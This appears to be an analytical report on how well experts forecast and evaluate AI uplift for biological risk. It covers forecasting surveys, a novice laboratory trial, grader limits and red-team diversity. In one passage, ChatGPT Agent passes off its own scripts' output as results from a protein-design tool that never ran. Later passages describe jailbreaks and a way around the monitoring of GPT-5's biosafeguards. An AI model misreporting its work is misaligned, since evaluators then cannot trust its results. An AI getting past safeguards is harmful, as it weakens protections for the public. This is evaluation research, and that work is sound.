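| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The trial was too small to measure a modest benefit, but it was large enough to show that most of these forecasts were too high. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about one in 250.

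The virologists were furthest from the result, although they knew the most about the work. But their two forecasts implied that models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists seem mainly to have misjudged how many beginners could do the work at all. The comparison is rough because it uses group medians and an uncertain pooled estimate, but it supports making the ability to predict beginners' mistakes an essential part of the competence profile.

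The gap between the virologists' forecasts and everyone else's wasn't statistically significant, and with only 17 virologists, it could partly be luck. However, Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If the groups had been equally good, the chance of finding no virologists in the top 15 would have been only about 1.5%. That calculation is less convincing than it looks, because it tests a pattern already visible in the results.

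Most participants in an earlier survey erred in the other direction. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

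Experts underestimated how well models would do on a written virology test and overestimated how many novices could use them to complete laboratory work. Knowing the subject evidently doesn't tell someone how fast AI will improve. The superforecasters were also wrong about the written test, so replacing virologists with them wouldn't have solved the problem. Neither survey included AI researchers as a separate group, so the results don't show whether they would have done better. An organisation can reasonably ask a virologist whether a current model's answer is correct, but it should treat their predictions about next year's models as a layperson's unless they have a record of getting such questions right.

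### Catastrophes without a track record

A laboratory trial can show experts that they were wrong, but nobody has a track record of predicting the outcome that matters most, an epidemic or attack that may never happen. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

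When experts disagree about the risk of an outbreak, waiting to see who is right would take too long. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, and the risk stays constant. It would take about 250 years without an outbreak for the evidence to favour the first expert by 20 to 1. Checking experts' calibration on other questions is some help, but an expert who is well calibrated about experiments may not be well calibrated about terrorism.

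The best reply is to break the judgement into steps and test as many as possible. For a novice who wants to cause an outbreak, an organisation could ask:

1. Would the model's safeguards let the help through?
2. Would the help be correct?
3. Could the novice carry it out?
4. Would anyone notice and stop them?
5. How many people would try?

Red-teamers can test the safeguards, virologists can check the answers, and a laboratory trial can measure how well novices do on harmless versions of the tasks. Firms that sell laboratory materials can test how well they screen orders. The number of people who would try is much harder to estimate, but experts can then argue about that number separately.

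Parry and colleagues tried part of this by asking people how different results from a future trial would change their forecasts. If 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without, the median forecast of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the real results, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Forecasts for the hypothetical results became more similar, but this is weak evidence of learning because participants had also seen each other's predictions.

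Conditional forecasts need checking once the condition is met. In the earlier survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the written test. AI had done so by the time Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, yet the median there was still 0.3%. The participants and the exact question differed, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Asking the original 46 experts again would have been more informative.

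Breaking a risk into steps doesn't produce a precise total. If an expert overestimates the probability of each of five steps by a factor of two, the combined estimate is 32 times too high. The list can also leave out a route nobody has thought of. OpenAI's original threshold concerned novices, and outside experts added the possibility that a model might also help people who are already experts. The steps are more useful for deciding what to test next than for calculating the chance of a catastrophe.

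### Models that know more than their graders

Ahmad and colleagues warned that graders will need to know more as models improve, and this already applies to written biology tests. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that the model exceeded all of SecureBio's expert human scores on such tests, although the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. The SecureBio talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes many of these tests as nearly saturated and adds that a lot of uncertainty remains about what models can actually do.

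Graders who know less than the model can make an evaluation worse. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a grader answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. The model and grader would disagree on 34% of the questions, and the model would be right in about four out of five of those cases. An organisation that trusted the grader would put the model's error rate at 34% instead of 10%.

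Something similar happened on an ordinary test of facts, where ChatGPT Agent scored 91.4% and the older o3 scored 95.4%. OpenAI looked into the difference and found cases in which the newer model had researched more thoroughly and exposed possible flaws in the marking guide.

Panels help somewhat. With three such graders, the majority is right 78% of the time, but when it disagrees with the model, the model is right about 71% of the time. It takes nine graders for the majority to be right in about half of these disagreements. A panel of real experts would have to be even larger, because a question that misleads one virologist will often mislead the others.

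AI-assisted review can find errors that people miss, as it did with FrontierMath's problems. But the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model under test, and someone still has to check its reviews. For one set of questions on biological risk, OpenAI used o1-preview to grade answers and compared the model's grades with those of "a trusted biosecurity expert". The quality of the grading therefore depends heavily on that one person's ability.

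People who know less than the model can still check how it got its answer. SecureBio gave ChatGPT Agent a task that required a protein-design tool, which the model couldn't install or run. It wrote its own scripts instead and presented their output as the tool's. Someone who read only the final answer might have accepted it, but a careful reader of the record could see that the tool had never run. Reviewers can also follow citations, repeat calculations and run code, even if they couldn't produce the answer themselves.

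**Outcome trials** avoid the problem because nobody has to know the right answer in advance. In Hong and colleagues' trial, instruments measured whether the cells were alive. But such trials need many participants and take a long time. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then.

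A stage that about half of novices can complete is easier to measure. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes only about 90 people per group. An organisation could run such trials regularly on a few stages and use experts to judge how the stages fit together. But as the three-stage example shows, a large improvement in one stage may make little difference to the final result.

### Experts with the same blind spots

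Vetting can make an expert group worse in one respect, by selecting people who think alike. Suppose the virologists who expected 30% of novices to succeed without a model had written an entry test on predicting how novices perform. A candidate who answered 7% would have lost marks, although that was almost exactly right. Adding more experts who passed the same test wouldn't have corrected the error.

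Red-teaming has the same problem. If each of five testers has a 50% chance of finding a flaw and they work in unrelated ways, the chance that all of them miss it is about 3%. If they all learned the same methods and try the same things, that chance could be close to 50%.

One remedy is to choose testers with different backgrounds. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for ways around GPT-5's biological safeguards. Half had substantial experience of attacking its earlier models, and half had backgrounds in computational biology. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours, and OpenAI judged that three of them contained specific, actionable information. The testers shared a chat channel to build on each other's discoveries, which probably saved time but may have drawn them towards the same ideas. Having testers work separately for the first few days would keep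 their approaches more varied.

Open challenges can reach people an organisation would never think to hire. Participants on Gray Swan's public platform made 28,367 attempts on the same safeguards and submitted 277 high-quality reports. OpenAI sorted these reports into six kinds of jailbreak, so even a large crowd can end up using only a few ideas.

Giving testers different information can help too. UK AISI, which had non-public details of OpenAI's safeguards, found a jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI said it was fixing. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours on the system and found a possible way around the monitoring, but using it made the model's answers much worse. These results suggest that an organisation shouldn't rely on one kind of tester, though they don't show which group was more skilled, because the two had different amounts of time and access.

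An organisation can also admit a few applicants who narrowly failed its entry test, chosen by lottery. If they find something that those who passed missed, the organisation should review the test. For judgements about novices, a panel could include a teacher of beginners and a superforecaster as well as virologists.

### Whether stricter vetting gives better results

OpenAI's system cards, the laboratory trial and the two forecasting surveys don't compare strictly vetted experts with loosely vetted ones, so they provide no evidence that a higher pass mark makes an evaluation more accurate. The same is true of Anthropic's account of its scored applications and Forum AI's account of its trial exercises.

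The closest evidence is that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than virologists did. This suggests that a record of accurate predictions may be a better basis for selection than subject knowledge when the task is to predict an outcome. But Parry and colleagues caution against drawing definitive conclusions from a single, noisy result, and the result doesn't show who would be better at checking a virology answer.

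Existing data could support a proper test. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the laboratory trial, recorded participants' searches and conversations with models, and it knows that 95 of the 153 completed the cell task. With its permission, an organisation could show experts some participants' early records and ask how likely each person was to succeed. Someone who predicted success every time would be right about 62% of the time, so a useful expert would have to beat that. The organisation would also need to show the records to some people who had failed its entry test, to tell whether passing made any difference.
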